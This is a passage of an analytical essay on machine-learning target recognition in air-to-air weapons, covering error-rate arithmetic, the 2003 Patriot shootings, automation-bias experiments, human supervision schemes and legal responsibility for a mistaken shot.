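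Other research from the same year suggests that developers can close some of this gap. Inkawhich and colleagues, including Air Force Research Laboratory scientists, trained recognisers entirely on computer-generated radar images of ground vehicles and tested them on real images. They reached more than 95% accuracy by varying the training images and combining several models. However, they tested on a fixed public collection, so they knew which vehicles would appear and could keep adjusting their methods, which an air force at war could not do with an enemy's new fighter.

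### Unfamiliar conditions, unknown types and deception

An overall accuracy score can hide a severe weakness in unusual conditions. If a recogniser is right 90% of the time in the conditions it was trained on and 25% of the time elsewhere, and one encounter in ten falls outside the familiar conditions, its average accuracy is about 84%. That is only slightly below 90%, but in the unfamiliar conditions crews get the wrong answer three times in four. Winter weather, a new viewing angle or a replacement sensor could make most of a squadron's encounters unfamiliar in the same week.

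People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, as the F-15 pilot did when he tried to identify camouflaged helicopters in a valley at high speed. An experienced pilot may at least notice that the view is poor. A recogniser can similarly be built to report its confidence, but this is useful only if the confidence is accurate. When it reports 90% confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten. Developers may find that the reported confidence is accurate in familiar conditions but inaccurate in others, as happened with Simpson's recogniser.

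Unfamiliar aircraft types are harder for both machines and people to identify. If a recogniser can label aircraft "unknown", engineers can make it stricter so that it mistakes fewer unfamiliar aircraft for enemies, but it will also miss more enemies. In a hypothetical test with 100 enemy fighters and 100 aircraft of types missing from the training data, a moderate setting might correctly reject 90 of the unfamiliar aircraft and miss 10 of the fighters. A stricter setting might reject 98 but miss 35. The choice between these settings isn't purely technical, because it depends on how many missed enemies an air force will accept to spare an unfamiliar aircraft.

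Osipovich's attack on KAL 007 shows that a person's doubt offers no protection if commanders ignore it. By his account to the inquiry, he did not know what type of aircraft he was facing, and he fired anyway because his commanders had made the decision. Software that classified the aircraft as "unknown" might have had no more effect on the same commanders.

Deception also makes test scores less reliable, because an error rate measured on ordinary traffic only predicts errors that occur by chance. An opponent will look for situations in which the software fails and try to create them, so an error that occurs once in a thousand ordinary encounters could occur in most of the encounters that matter. The opponent might want an attacking aircraft to look harmless, or a friendly or civilian one to look hostile. Militaries have long used decoys and false signals to deceive people too, but a trick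 that fools one copy of the software can fool every copy.

Combining different kinds of sensor makes deception harder, because a false radar echo does not also give off the right heat. It offers less protection if the software gives one sensor enough weight to override the others. Similarly, the crew kept the F-14 label on Iran Air 655 because they gave more weight to the reported military code than to the civil code and the steady climb.

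### Twenty enemies among a thousand aircraft

Even a recogniser that works exactly as tested can be wrong about half the aircraft it calls hostile. Suppose it examines 1,000 aircraft, of which 20 are hostile, and it catches 95% of the hostile aircraft and mislabels 2% of the rest as hostile. It correctly flags 19 aircraft and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 980. About half of the roughly 39 aircraft it calls hostile are therefore friendly, neutral or civilian.

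This recogniser labels about 979 of the 1,000 aircraft correctly, an overall accuracy of 97.9%. A program that called every aircraft harmless would be 98% accurate and never find an enemy. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from an advertised accuracy of 98% unless the developer also says how many hostile aircraft were in the test.

The same arithmetic applies to people. The table compares the recogniser with more cautious hypothetical crews, who catch 90% of hostile aircraft and mislabel 1% of the rest as hostile.

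| Hostile aircraft in 1,000 | Who identifies | Hostile aircraft caught | Others called hostile | Share of "hostile" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Software | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| 20 | Crews | 18 | About 10 | 65% |
| 500 | Software | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 500 | Crews | 450 | 5 | 99% |

Neither machines nor people are more reliable in every situation. When enemies are rare, the software finds one more enemy than the crews do but endangers ten more aircraft that are not enemies. When half the aircraft are hostile, it finds 25 more enemies and endangers five more aircraft that are not. An air force defending its cities against bombers might prefer the software, while one patrolling a peacetime border would have good reason to prefer the crews. Kendall's condition that the machine be "better" than the person cannot be tested until someone decides how to weigh missing an enemy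 against mislabeling another aircraft as one.

If the software is to produce one wrong label for every 19 right ones when enemies are this rare, it can mislabel only about one in 1,000 of the other aircraft, a twentieth of the earlier rate. Testers would need many thousands of recordings of harmless aircraft to confirm such a low rate. Recordings of airliners are easy to collect, but many recordings of the same few types from the same few angles would not show how the software handles rarer aircraft.

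An average error rate also doesn't show which crews bear the risk. Suppose 40 of the 980 harmless aircraft are transports of a type missing from the training data. If the recogniser calls half of them hostile and makes no other mistakes, it mislabels 20 of the 980 harmless aircraft, or about 2%. But the crews of those transports would face a 50% chance of their aircraft being labelled hostile.

A wrong label doesn't have to lead to a wrong shot, because someone can check it first. For example, a person might compare each of the 39 labels with separate evidence, such as a flight plan or a track back to an airfield. If this check removes 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones, about 18 right labels and two wrong ones remain, so 90% of the remaining labels are right. A checker who looks at the same radar picture as the software, or tends to trust whatever the software reports, will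 remove far fewer wrong labels.

The calculation gives a much better result for a seeker that is looking for a target a crew has already chosen. In the earlier example of lock-on after launch, the chosen target was alone in the acquisition basket in 97 shots out of 100. Suppose that in each of the other three shots the seeker found only a harmless stray. With the same error rates, the seeker would accept about 92 of the 97 correct targets and, on average, 0.06 of the three strays, so more than 99.9% of the aircraft it accepted would be the right ones. The figure is this high mainly because the crew had already identified the target. If an uncrewed jet used the same recogniser to search through the thousand aircraft, about half of its "hostile" labels would be wrong. A good record in ordinary missile shots is therefore weak evidence on whether the software should be allowed to search for its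 own targets. Even the 99.9% figure assumes that the strays are a random mix, but in a battle they may be friendly fighters that resemble the target.

### Why the comparison is still open

Air forces have not published the data needed for a fair comparison. For people, the data would have to include every occasion on which a crew identified an aircraft, including the correct identifications and the times they held fire. Inquiries cover only the disasters, so they show how identification fails but not how often. Even a public record with no errors would leave a lot of doubt if it covered few cases. If an air force's pilots shot down 40 aircraft and every one was an enemy, their true rate of wrong shots could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

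Governments also release this kind of information slowly, if at all. The Soviet Union recovered the flight recorders of KAL 007 in 1983, but ICAO did not receive them until January 1993. The United States had published a transcript of the attack, but according to ACIG, a website for military aviation enthusiasts, it covered the Soviet pilots' radio frequency and not that of their ground controllers. Outsiders therefore could not read the controllers' doubts for nearly ten years. Recordings from a modern missile seeker would be even more sensitive, because they could help an enemy work out what the seeker can detect.

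No public test has compared recognition software with crews on the same task. Such a test would give both the same sensor recordings of friendly, enemy and civilian aircraft and the same time to answer, then count how often each mistook friendly or civilian aircraft for enemies and how often each failed to recognise enemies. It would have to include aircraft types and conditions that the software's developers had not seen. An air force could run this test in secret, and may have done so. Without the results, outsiders cannot check a government's claim that its software is better than its pilots.

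People and software also rarely work separately, so it is hard to attribute errors to one or the other. The Vincennes crew misread a computer that was mostly right. In 2003, the software of an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and the operators accepted the classification and fired, killing two airmen. People and software both contributed to each failure.

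Even a system that identified every aircraft type correctly would not establish that an attack was lawful or wise. If the aircraft over Sakhalin had been an RC-135, it would have been an unarmed reconnaissance plane leaving Soviet airspace in peacetime. If Iran Air 655 had been an F-14, its pilot might have been on a routine flight, unaware of the battle below. An aircraft's type does not show who operates it or what its pilot intends. Software may eventually help answer those questions too, by comparing flight paths and radio traffic, but evidence of intent is much weaker than evidence of physical features such as length.

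In each of the three historical cases, the software would have helped by warning against a shot that people had already decided to take. An air force could use a recogniser this way without letting it start an attack. The crew would still have to identify the target, and if the recogniser classified it with high confidence as an airliner or a friendly type, the system would block the launch until someone looked again. A recogniser with a high rate of false "hostile" labels could still do this job well, because a "hostile" label would not authorise a launch. However, an enemy that learned to look like an airliner could exploit the block, and a crew under attack might not have time to override it.

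## Is there time for a person to decide, and does supervision work?

A crew under attack may have only seconds to override its software, but most decisions in long-range air combat come earlier and allow more time. People can approve a target before anyone fires, approve a shot that an uncrewed jet proposes, or try to call off a missile in flight. Lack of time is the main obstacle in only some of these cases. In others, the radio link fails or one person has too much to watch. A person who has enough time can still approve a mistaken shot, as an American Patriot crew did in 2003.

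### What limits people at each stage

In the hypothetical 60 km shot described earlier, the crew had 150 seconds between detecting the other aircraft and reaching firing distance. They could use that time to compare radar evidence, ask a controller or check a flight plan. Time is short when an enemy appears at close range without warning. At longer range, crews are more likely to lack information than time, and extra time helps only if someone uses it to find out more. The Soviet commanders in the KAL 007 case had over an hour but never tried to contact the aircraft on the distress frequency.

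When an uncrewed jet proposes a shot, someone elsewhere has to approve or reject it before the chance to fire passes. In the earlier example of two uncrewed jets flying at each other, approval had to come within about 21 seconds. One attentive person with a working link could manage that, but it becomes harder when the same person directs several jets, perhaps while flying another aircraft. Suppose a pilot controls four jets, each proposes a target every two minutes, and each proposal takes 10 seconds to check. The checks take up only a third of the pilot's time. But if the four jets meet an enemy formation together and all propose targets at once, the pilot answers after 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and the last two answers come too late.

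Approving an attack on the whole formation would take one check instead of four. US policy lets an operator select a specific group of targets, but one misidentification could lead to four wrong shots. Workload is therefore the likely limit when the controller is nearby and the link is strong, but the link is likely to fail first when the controller is far away and the enemy is jamming.

A crew can call off a missile only if it accepts recall orders, and it is unclear whether the AMRAAM does. If it does, the crew in the 46-second example has about 35 seconds before the seeker switches on, which is long enough to act on a controller's warning. Time becomes the constraint in the last 12 seconds. Suppose the missile could send back what its seeker detected, taking two seconds, and the recall order took one second to arrive. The person would then have nine seconds to recognise the aircraft and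 decide, possibly while dodging an enemy missile.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and its display showed the supposed missile coming straight at the crew. The crew sent an electronic query, received no reply and fired. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

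The computer identified missiles partly by how they flew. Its programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. This was a fault in criteria that people had chosen, and nothing in the inquiry suggests that machine learning was involved.

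The crew had few ways to check the computer. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. They had no codes loaded for an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The encrypted query worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The airmen did not know that their aircraft had stopped identifying itself.

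Training also encouraged the crew to accept the classification. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised more against generic threats than on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The minute was long enough to correct the mistake, but the crew had good reason to think that using all of it was dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they waited.

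*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and listed the failed transponder, the broad criteria and the weak rules of engagement among the contributing factors. A person decided to fire and followed the rules, but this gave the Tornado very little protection because that person's main evidence was the computer's own label and a missing transponder reply.

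In early April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to the AI Incident Database, which lists The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under both shootings, the system misclassified the jet and approval to fire followed. The British inquiry did not cover this shooting, so there is less evidence about how the crew reached their decision. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents to a combination of human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

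### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice despite good evidence for it. Both have led to disasters in air defence. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong label, while the crew of the Vincennes disregarded accurate readings from their combat system.

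Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use such advice in an online experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, all partly hidden. In the example above, a person would have about as long to identify an aircraft from a missile's seeker data.

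In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. Half of the advice was wrong. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were more likely to do so when the aircraft was harder to see, and slightly more likely when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

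Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, an operator who has taken a short introductory course could be more likely to follow bad advice than one who has taken no course.

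These rates measure how often people changed their minds, which is not the same as automation bias, because someone who changed an answer may have been correcting a mistake. Participants also averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to trust their own judgment over that of an adviser described as well tested.

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this kind of work, and that there was no reason to expect such personnel to perform the task differently from civilians. But the participants had only five practice rounds, and a fighter pilot or air defence operator has trained for much longer. The participants were also in no danger, had no colleague to call, and could not kill anyone by answering wrongly.

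A later study found that future officers did behave differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, civilians of similar age who had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully was enough to find the answer, the researchers estimate that cadets switched to a wrong answer after about 8% of the AI's wrong recommendations, and civilians after about 18%. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been well tested than to whether it was human.

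This is evidence against the claim, made by the campaign group ARI and others, that trust in automation turns supervision into rubber-stamping. It is weaker evidence that military training makes the difference. The cadets were volunteers, not pilots, and took the survey three years after the civilians. In the researchers' statistical model, the cadets' greater knowledge of AI did not account for the gap between the two groups.

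Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of good software a much bigger problem than blind trust. This second result needs more caution. They meant to count only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With two possible answers and advice that was right half the time, the AI should contradict the first answer in about half of all trials. But they counted 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier trials in which a cadet received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44% ≈ 519). In some of the 45%, participants may therefore have agreed with the correct advice from the start.

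The experiment is hard to apply to weapons because it differed from combat in two ways. Participants identified each aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's label first. The experiment's AI was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review finding that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator whose software proposes a wrong target once in 1,000 times may see years of correct proposals before one that should be stopped. Better recognition software would then make fewer wrong proposals, but people would be less likely to catch those that remain.

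### Pilots' trust and the September hearing

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme has tried to measure pilots' trust in AI during flight. Researchers fitted an L-29 training jet with sensors that recorded the physical responses of a pilot in the back seat, while a safety pilot in the front followed control instructions from an AI so that the software seemed to be flying. Such readings can indicate whether a pilot is at ease with how the software manoeuvres, but a relaxed pilot might be slow to notice that the software is heading for the wrong aircraft. The HAVE HEAT intercepts, described in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026), tested the software's use of real sensor data, not how well people could supervise it.

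Politicians have paid more attention to AI that finds targets on the ground. On 16 September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This may have been the hearing described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a notice from the congressional Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that lists witnesses from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch and mentions growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control".

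The warning fits ground targeting better than an ordinary air-to-air shot. Kahn and colleagues report that during the war with Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. In earlier use, a unit of 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, but the smaller unit has far fewer people who might notice an error. A fighter pilot usually deals with a few aircraft at a time, but the job will become more like ground targeting with Maven if one pilot has to judge proposals from many uncrewed jets.

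### Remedies and their costs

One way to save time is to approve attacks in advance within a set area and period. An uncrewed jet could then fire without waiting for an answer, even if the enemy jammed its link. But the person would be approving attacks on aircraft that nobody has yet seen. Suppose other traffic averages one aircraft per 10,000 square kilometres, flying in random directions at 0.25 km/s, and an operator approves attacks in a square 50 km on each side. On average, about 0.3 of these aircraft would be in the square at some point during a one-minute approval, 1.2 during ten minutes and 6 during an hour. A short time limit therefore exposes far fewer of them to attack. But the shorter the period, the more often the jet needs new approval, which requires a working link. A jet that fires under advance approval would also normally need the Pentagon's senior review.

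Another option is a veto, under which the jet announces its target and fires unless someone objects. This suits a busy pilot, who has to respond only when something is wrong. However, the pilot has to notice the mistake without being prompted. The West Point study did not test whether people miss mistakes when nothing prompts them, because participants always had to respond to the advice in front of them.

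A pilot cannot object to a shot while the link to the jet is down, so an air force could make the jet hold fire until the link returns. In an invented example, a jet proposes 100 shots, five of them at the wrong aircraft, and the link is down for 20% of them. If the jet is allowed to fire without the link, it takes 20 shots that nobody can stop, one of them at the wrong aircraft. If it has to hold fire, it also loses the 19 correct shots. An air force defending a city might accept the one wrong shot, but one patrolling near airliners probably should not. Holding fire also gives an enemy a reason to jam the link, as a missile that disables itself does. As a compromise, the air force could let the jet finish an attack on an aircraft that a person approved before the link failed, provided the jet has tracked that aircraft continuously since.

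Better displays would have fewer drawbacks in combat. The Patriot crew's screen showed them a symbol for an anti-radiation missile. If it had also listed the evidence for that label, the crew could have seen how much depended on a flight path and a missing reply, and that one set of query codes was not loaded. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, and the most effective designs prompted people to verify an answer independently. One such design would ask operators to classify the aircraft themselves before showing them the software's answer, as in the experiment. This would take several extra seconds per target, which a crew would have time for at long range but not when a missile was already coming at them.

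Some of the simplest fixes do not involve AI. After the Tornado shooting, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning work for every kind of transponder failure. With either measure, the airmen might have learned that their aircraft was not answering the battery's query, and procedures already existed for aircraft that could not answer.

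Training could include false alarms, so that crews practise refusing a shot. This takes simulator time, and a crew that has learned to doubt its system will sometimes doubt it when it is right. Training also cannot make up for bad orders. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator's own bias from standing procedures that tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The Patriot crew did what they had learned to do, so teaching operators about automation bias would have achieved little unless the army also changed its instructions on when to fire.

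In July 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in Congress introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). For the act's first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A pilot might do this by asking a controller where the contact took off, which would be a real check because the controller's evidence would not come from the same software. Asking would take time and require a working link, and both are scarce in a fight.

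The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, so having a person merely watch might satisfy it. It would also exempt missile defence, so it might not cover a Patriot crew that fired at what its computer had classified as an incoming missile. Yet the Tornado case is among the best evidence that such crews need an independent check.

A separate proposal in the House version of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports or influences decisions to use force, including "engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover software that labels a contact as hostile before a pilot fires, which the Pentagon's directive on weapons may not cover. They could require the kinds of displays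 and training described above, but would not by themselves give anyone more time to decide.

### How to test a veto

Counting vetoes would not show whether supervision works. Suppose three crews in a simulator each receive 100 correct proposals and 100 wrong ones.

| Crew | Correct proposals allowed | Wrong proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 3 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| C | 92 | 80 |

Crew A approves nearly everything, so its veto is nominal. Crew B objects most often, 100 times, but is about as likely to stop a correct proposal as a wrong one. Crew C objects 88 times and is the only crew whose objections depend much on whether the target is right. A test of supervision should measure how much more often a crew stops wrong proposals than correct ones, and whether it does so before the missile launches.

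A realistic trial would make wrong proposals much rarer than this, because people who expect a mistake every other time will look for one. If one proposal in 50 were wrong, 20 crews with 100 proposals each would see 40 wrong ones between them. If they stopped 30, their success rate would be 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Testers would therefore need many crews or long sessions. They would also have to give each operator as many jets as they would have in combat, let several proposals arrive at once, and include wrong proposals that looked convincing, such as one to attack a friendly fighter with a dead transponder.

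Testers could measure what the supervisor adds by running the same proposals without one and comparing the numbers of wrong shots and missed enemies. They could test recall by telling a crew at different moments after a simulated launch that the target was friendly, and recording how late the warning could come and still save the aircraft. In some runs they should cut the radio link without warning, because a veto that fails when the enemy jams the radio would be of little use in the situations where supporters of autonomy expect autonomy to be needed.

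## Who answers for a wrong shot, and what existing law requires

The law places every duty connected with an air-to-air shot on people and states, not on the missile. If a missile that used machine learning to recognise targets destroyed an airliner, the state that fired it would be the most likely to be held responsible. A court could punish the pilot or a commander only for their own wrongdoing, and might find none. What investigators could establish would depend largely on data that may be lost with the missile.

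### Duties before and after launch

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects and to attack only military objectives. An enemy fighter is a military objective. A scheduled airliner is a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if, for example, the enemy uses it to carry troops.

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, has the fullest treaty text on this. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods with a view to minimising civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew under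 fire therefore does not have to make every check that a crew on a quiet patrol could make.

The protocol applies less directly to air combat than to bombing because its detailed rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. For operations in the air, Article 57 separately requires "all reasonable precautions". According to the ICRC's commentary, this is slightly less demanding than requiring all feasible precautions. In a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, experts convened by Harvard University applied the stricter standard. They concluded that forces must take all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective, using evidence such as its radar and infrared signatures, transponder codes, speed and altitude. The manual does not bind any state, but the experts meant it to restate existing law.

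More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States, Israel, Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan are not, but customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they accept them as law, still obliges them to distinguish civilian from military targets and to take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. The captain of the Vincennes applied the opposite presumption when he looked for proof that the approaching aircraft was harmless.

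The duty to cancel is hard to apply to a missile in flight. A crew that learns 20 seconds after launch that the contact is an airliner must call the missile off if they can, but they may have no way to do so. No rule specifically requires that a weapon can be recalled after firing, and some weapons, such as artillery shells, can't be. The duty to choose methods that minimise civilian harm provides a narrower argument for recall. If an air force has two missiles that perform equally well and only one can be recalled, it should use that one near an air route.

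The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, separately protects airliners. After the Soviet Union shot down KAL 007, ICAO's member states added Article 3 bis, which obliges states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, without changing their rights under the UN Charter, such as self-defence. The article came into force in 1998 for the states that had ratified it, including Russia. The United States has not ratified it but has treated the rule as customary law, for instance when Cuba shot down two light aircraft in 1996.

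Lawyers disagree about how far Article 3 bis applies in war, because another article of the convention preserves the freedom of action of states at war. In May 2025 ICAO's governing council found that Russia had breached its obligations in the downing of MH17, despite the fighting in eastern Ukraine at the time. Russia rejects the finding.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone fires it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review any new weapon it develops or acquires and determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This applies to buyers as well as manufacturers, so a party to the protocol that imports a missile must do its own review, even if it has only the seller's test data. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them.

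The phrase "some or all circumstances" matters in a review of a seeker because the missile's legality can depend on where it is used. If a missile reliably finds its target in an empty sky but picks the wrong aircraft half the time in a crowded one, its use is lawful in the first case and very doubtful in the second. Reviewers could approve it on the condition that crews keep the data link working near air routes, but they would need separate error rates for each situation.

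Retraining makes it harder to say when a weapon is new. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons, the ICRC advises states to examine modifications that alter a weapon's function, and a retrained recogniser may accept as targets aircraft that the old one rejected. Lockheed Martin retrained within minutes for its F-35 test, and a full legal review of each new version would defeat the purpose of such speed. Reviewers could instead set a limit in advance, such as no more than one airliner in 1,000 wrongly accepted as a target. If a new version accepted none in 3,000 independent and representative recordings of airliners, testers could be about 95% confident that it met the limit. A version that failed the test would need further legal review.

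### One airliner and four possible defendants

Suppose a pilot correctly identifies an enemy fighter 60 km away and fires a missile at it, as the rules of engagement allow. The pilot turns away, the data link fails, and the fighter dives out of the seeker's view. The seeker then detects an airliner a few kilometres from the fighter's predicted position, the learned recogniser classifies it as a target, and the missile destroys it.

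Courts judge the pilot on what the pilot knew or should have found out before firing. Attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker intends it, and this pilot intended to hit a fighter. Some international judges have also accepted recklessness, which might cover a pilot who saw the airliner on radar and fired across its path anyway. National military law can also punish negligence, such as failing to check for civil traffic when orders required it. Even then, a conviction is far from certain. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the US Air Force court-martialled one officer, an AWACS controller, and the court acquitted him.

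A commander may have had more influence over the outcome than the pilot, because commanders decide whether crews may fire across an open air route and whether they must keep the link working until the seeker switches on. Command responsibility, the doctrine under which commanders answer for crimes they should have prevented, would probably not apply. It requires a crime by a subordinate, but a missile is not a subordinate and the pilot may have committed no crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander was personally at fault, for instance by ignoring reports that the latest software had started accepting airliners as targets.

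The developer has strong protection in American courts. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear what counts as a precise specification for a recogniser that learned its rules from data, though a required error rate might be enough.

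Courts may dismiss families' lawsuits before any argument about specifications. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis combat system on the ship that shot the plane down. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both in 1992 because they arose from combat. If a developer had concealed failed tests, the government could still pursue it for fraud, but the company would be punished for deceiving the government, not for the deaths.

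The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because international law attributes the acts of a country's armed forces to the country, even when those forces exceed their orders. The families' government would have to show that the shot broke a rule, but not which engineer or officer made the mistake. The firing state could argue that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the law of armed conflict. The families' government would have a better argument under Article 3 bis, because its text contains no exception for mistakes. States can also pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iran Air 655's victims.

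Small changes to the facts would change who is most exposed.

| What investigators find | Who would most likely answer, besides the state |
|---|---|
| The pilot saw the airliner near the missile's path and fired anyway | The pilot, and anyone who knowingly approved the shot |
| Orders allowed shots across an open air route without a check | The commander who issued them |
| The developer hid test results showing that the recogniser accepted airliners | The company and the managers involved |
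| Officials fielded a retrained version without repeating the airliner tests | Those officials, probably through discipline and not prosecution |
| Everyone followed sound procedures, and a rare error occurred | Perhaps nobody |

### Sparrow's argument and the reply

The last row of the table is close to the situation that worried the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that with an autonomous weapon neither the designers, the commanders nor the machine can fill that role. Designers cannot control what a machine does once it learns and acts for itself, and they are even less responsible if they warned users about its limits. Commanders give the orders, but the more autonomous the weapon is, the less their orders determine whom it attacks. The machine cannot meaningfully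 be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, and compared them to child soldiers, who act for themselves without being fully responsible for what they do.

The usual answer is that the people who approved and used the weapon are responsible. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

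The reply is largely right for a missile with a frozen recogniser. Sparrow had in mind machines that form their own plans and learn from experience, and a frozen recogniser does neither. Testers can also measure how often it errs. Suppose they find that it accepts 5% of airliners as targets, and that a lone airliner ends up in the acquisition basket in one shot out of 100. The missile would then attack an airliner about once in 2,000 shots. Officials who approve it for that use have accepted this risk, and over 400 shots the chance of at least one such attack is about 18%. They cannot predict which flight it will hit, but they can decide whether the rate is tolerable and whether crews should fire near air routes. If nobody measured the rate, the officials who fielded the missile anyway are open to blame for that.

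The official's version of the reply is too convenient in starting with the operator. In the airliner case, the pilot had no way to inspect the recogniser or stop the missile. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for how blame can fall on the person nearest to an automated system when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. To be fair to pilots, a reply to Sparrow has to include the people who set the thresholds, skipped the tests or wrote the orders among those responsible.

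Sparrow's problem partly remains, because thorough tests can miss a failure that nobody had reason to expect, especially in learned software, and dozens of people may each have done their job reasonably well. But accidents without a culprit also happen with ordinary machinery, and the law of armed conflict doesn't require somebody to be blameworthy for every civilian death. The state can still compensate the families and withdraw the missile. Sparrow's conclusion follows only if these measures are not enough, and evidence on seekers cannot settle that moral judgment about war. The question becomes more pressing for a weapon that keeps learning in combat.

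### What an investigator would need

An investigator would need two sets of records to place a case in the right row of that table. The first, from the shot, should include the evidence used to identify the target, the orders, the messages sent over the data link, and everything the seeker detected. For each candidate aircraft, it should also show the recogniser's score, the threshold for accepting a target, and how much weight the software gave to position and appearance. The second, from before the shot, should include the exact software version, its test results, the types of aircraft in its training data, and who approved it.

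Suppose the log shows that the airliner scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.60, and the previous software version scores the same signal at only 0.41. Retraining then raised the score above the threshold, and the investigator would ask who checked the new version. If the log instead shows that the software switched to accepting any aircraft after losing the fighter, the fault is in a documented design decision.

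Unlike a pilot's decision, a learned recogniser's decision can be run again, provided the recogniser was frozen and the investigator has the original sensor data and the right version of the software. By changing one thing at a time, such as the viewing angle or the cloud behind the airliner, the investigator could find out what led to the wrong answer.

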